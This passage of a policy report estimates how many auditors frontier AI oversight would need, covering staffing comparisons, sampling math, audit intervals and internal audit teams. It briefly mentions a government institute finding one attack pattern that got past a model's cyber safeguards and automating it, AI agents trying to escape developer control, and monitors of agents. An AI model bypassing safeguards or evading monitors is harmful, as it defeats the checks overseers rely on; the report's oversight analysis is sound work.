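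"Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?" concludes that government staff or government-appointed experts should run the most sensitive tests of AI models. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run simpler tests that need no access to a model's inner workings. This is another version of the division of labor described above, with METR and Apollo either working for the government or doing the less sensitive tests.

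The next table gives the study's figures for American public bodies in seven of the nine regimes. Stein and colleagues scaled each number to an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024.

| Field | Public staff who work on audits | Equivalent for AI in 2024 | Share who are technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
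| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 70–90% |

One estimate, based on the fields most like AI, is that a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of public auditors. Even the low end of that estimate would exceed the 72 people at METR and Apollo combined, most of whom do work other than auditing.

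The scaled figures are very rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The largest multiplies about 40 nuclear security staff by at least 31, because the market for nuclear cybersecurity is so small. The American AI industry has also grown so much since 2024 that the same method would now give much higher numbers, even though the number of frontier developers has changed far less. The low figure for accounting is also misleading, because it counts only two government employees who deal with the accounting oversight board and leaves out the board's own staff, who do the oversight.

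Stein and colleagues' estimates for individual tasks provide a better comparison. They add up to between about 47 and 430 person-months of testing for each new model or significant update, including studies of how people use the model and how it affects society. The release checks take only three person-months in the high case. At these rates, testing 22 models would occupy between 86 and about 790 people full-time for a year. The upper figure is hard to believe, since evaluators in 2026 ran useful tests with far fewer people, partly because AI now does some of the reading. But three person-months of release checks may well be too few for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

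Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government body can do difficult technical work on frontier models. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had provided. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that repeated the attack automatically. An auditor checking whether safeguards work would need these skills.

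The institute also started with more money than METR or Apollo. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that became the institute. In METR's best six months of fundraising so far, in 2026, donors promised it about $71 million. However, the founding sum is a poor guide to how many of the institute's staff could work on audits today, and British taxpayers might object to paying for annual audits of six American companies.

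Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body keep some spare capacity, which would help when several models come out at once. A small nonprofit can afford this only if its staff have other useful work. Parliament or Congress could also give the public body the power to demand evidence, so that it could spend less time negotiating. More government money would pay for compute, but the developer would still control access to an unreleased model unless the law said otherwise.

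Governments would have to compete for the same specialists as everyone else, usually with lower salaries. If many of a hundred new public auditors came from METR, Apollo or developers' safety teams, the field would grow by fewer than a hundred people. A public auditor could partly ease this shortage by recruiting investigators and compliance staff from other agencies, since about half of the staff who oversee nuclear cybersecurity are not technical specialists (see table).

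Britain's institute could help with model tests now. An American body with hundreds of auditors is years away at best, because the White House prefers that the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the leading companies first needed to agree on what they wanted.

### Less work in each audit

Auditors can stretch the capacity they already have by checking less. They rarely need to examine every record to find out whether a company usually follows its own rules. If a fraction *p* of the records contains a problem and the auditor picks *n* of them at random from a large collection, then:

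*chance of finding at least one problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If staff mishandled 5% of safety alerts, an auditor who checked 59 randomly chosen alerts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the company had 5,000 alerts or 500,000. If staff mishandled only 1%, the auditor would have to check 299 for the same chance, which a small team could still manage.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. To have a 95% chance of finding something that occurs in one of every 10,000 records, an auditor would have to check almost 30,000 records. An AI agent that tries to escape its developer's control might do so only once. For such risks, it makes more sense to have AI search all the records and people review what it finds. Sampling also requires a complete list of the records, which the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did not have at first.

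Longer intervals between audits save more work. Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months, according to Gomez and colleagues. If the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had an audit every year and the other eight companies with frameworks had one every two years, there would be eight audits a year instead of twelve, and the middle case would need 33 people instead of 50. If accounting and security firms also did five of the 12.5 person-months in each audit, the specialist evaluators would need only 20 people.

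A company can become more dangerous between audits. A developer audited every two years could release a much stronger model a month after its audit. The schedule therefore needs triggers for an earlier review, such as a serious incident, an unexpected gain in ability or a decision that skipped a required approval. Gomez and colleagues point to rapid reviews in other fields, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance than a full audit. Two people working for eight weeks would use about 3.7 person-months, less than a third of the staff time for an audit in the middle case.

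Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would expire automatically when an important condition no longer held. For example, an auditor might conclude that a monitor was adequate as long as agents could not reach the internet. If the developer then gave them internet access, the auditor would have to reexamine the monitor but would not have to redo the rest of the audit. This saves work only if someone notices the change, so the developer has to report such changes or let software track them.

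Software can also check some controls continuously. Gomez and colleagues think this would keep findings current and spare a developer's staff from repeated requests for documents. But it needs a large upfront investment, and somebody has to audit the software. It would probably not save a small evaluator much time in 2027, even if it became very useful later.

The biggest saving could come from the developers' own auditors. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, and listed companies and banks commonly have one. The White House accord already requires each signatory to set up an internal team that checks whether its controls work. If external evaluators could rely on those teams for half of the work in the middle case, they would need 25 people instead of 50. Developers can also recruit technical staff more easily than METR can, and internal auditors can read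 sensitive material without taking it outside the company.

Setting up a good internal audit team takes time. Gomez and colleagues cite the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. For AI developers, they favor having an internal chief audit executive run the program and bring in outside specialists when necessary. A developer could start that way in early 2027, though it might then want to hire those specialists from METR or Apollo.

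METR has done reviews that rely heavily on a company's own work. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. It also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, by reading about them, without testing the model itself. Both reviews produced useful criticism with less access than a full evaluation would have needed, but they could not establish that everything the companies told METR was true.

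Outsiders have good reason to distrust a company that checks itself. Internal auditors may have helped design the controls they examine, or may fear that delaying a profitable release would hurt their careers. Gomez and colleagues mention Boeing, where auditors of the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. They recommend that internal auditors report directly to the board and observe a waiting period before auditing their own former work.

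External auditors can test an internal team before relying on it. Repeating 59 of its checks, chosen at random, would give them a 95% chance of finding an error if at least 5% of the checks were wrong. If they found several errors, they would have to do much more of the audit themselves, so an evaluator that planned for 25 people might need closer to 50.
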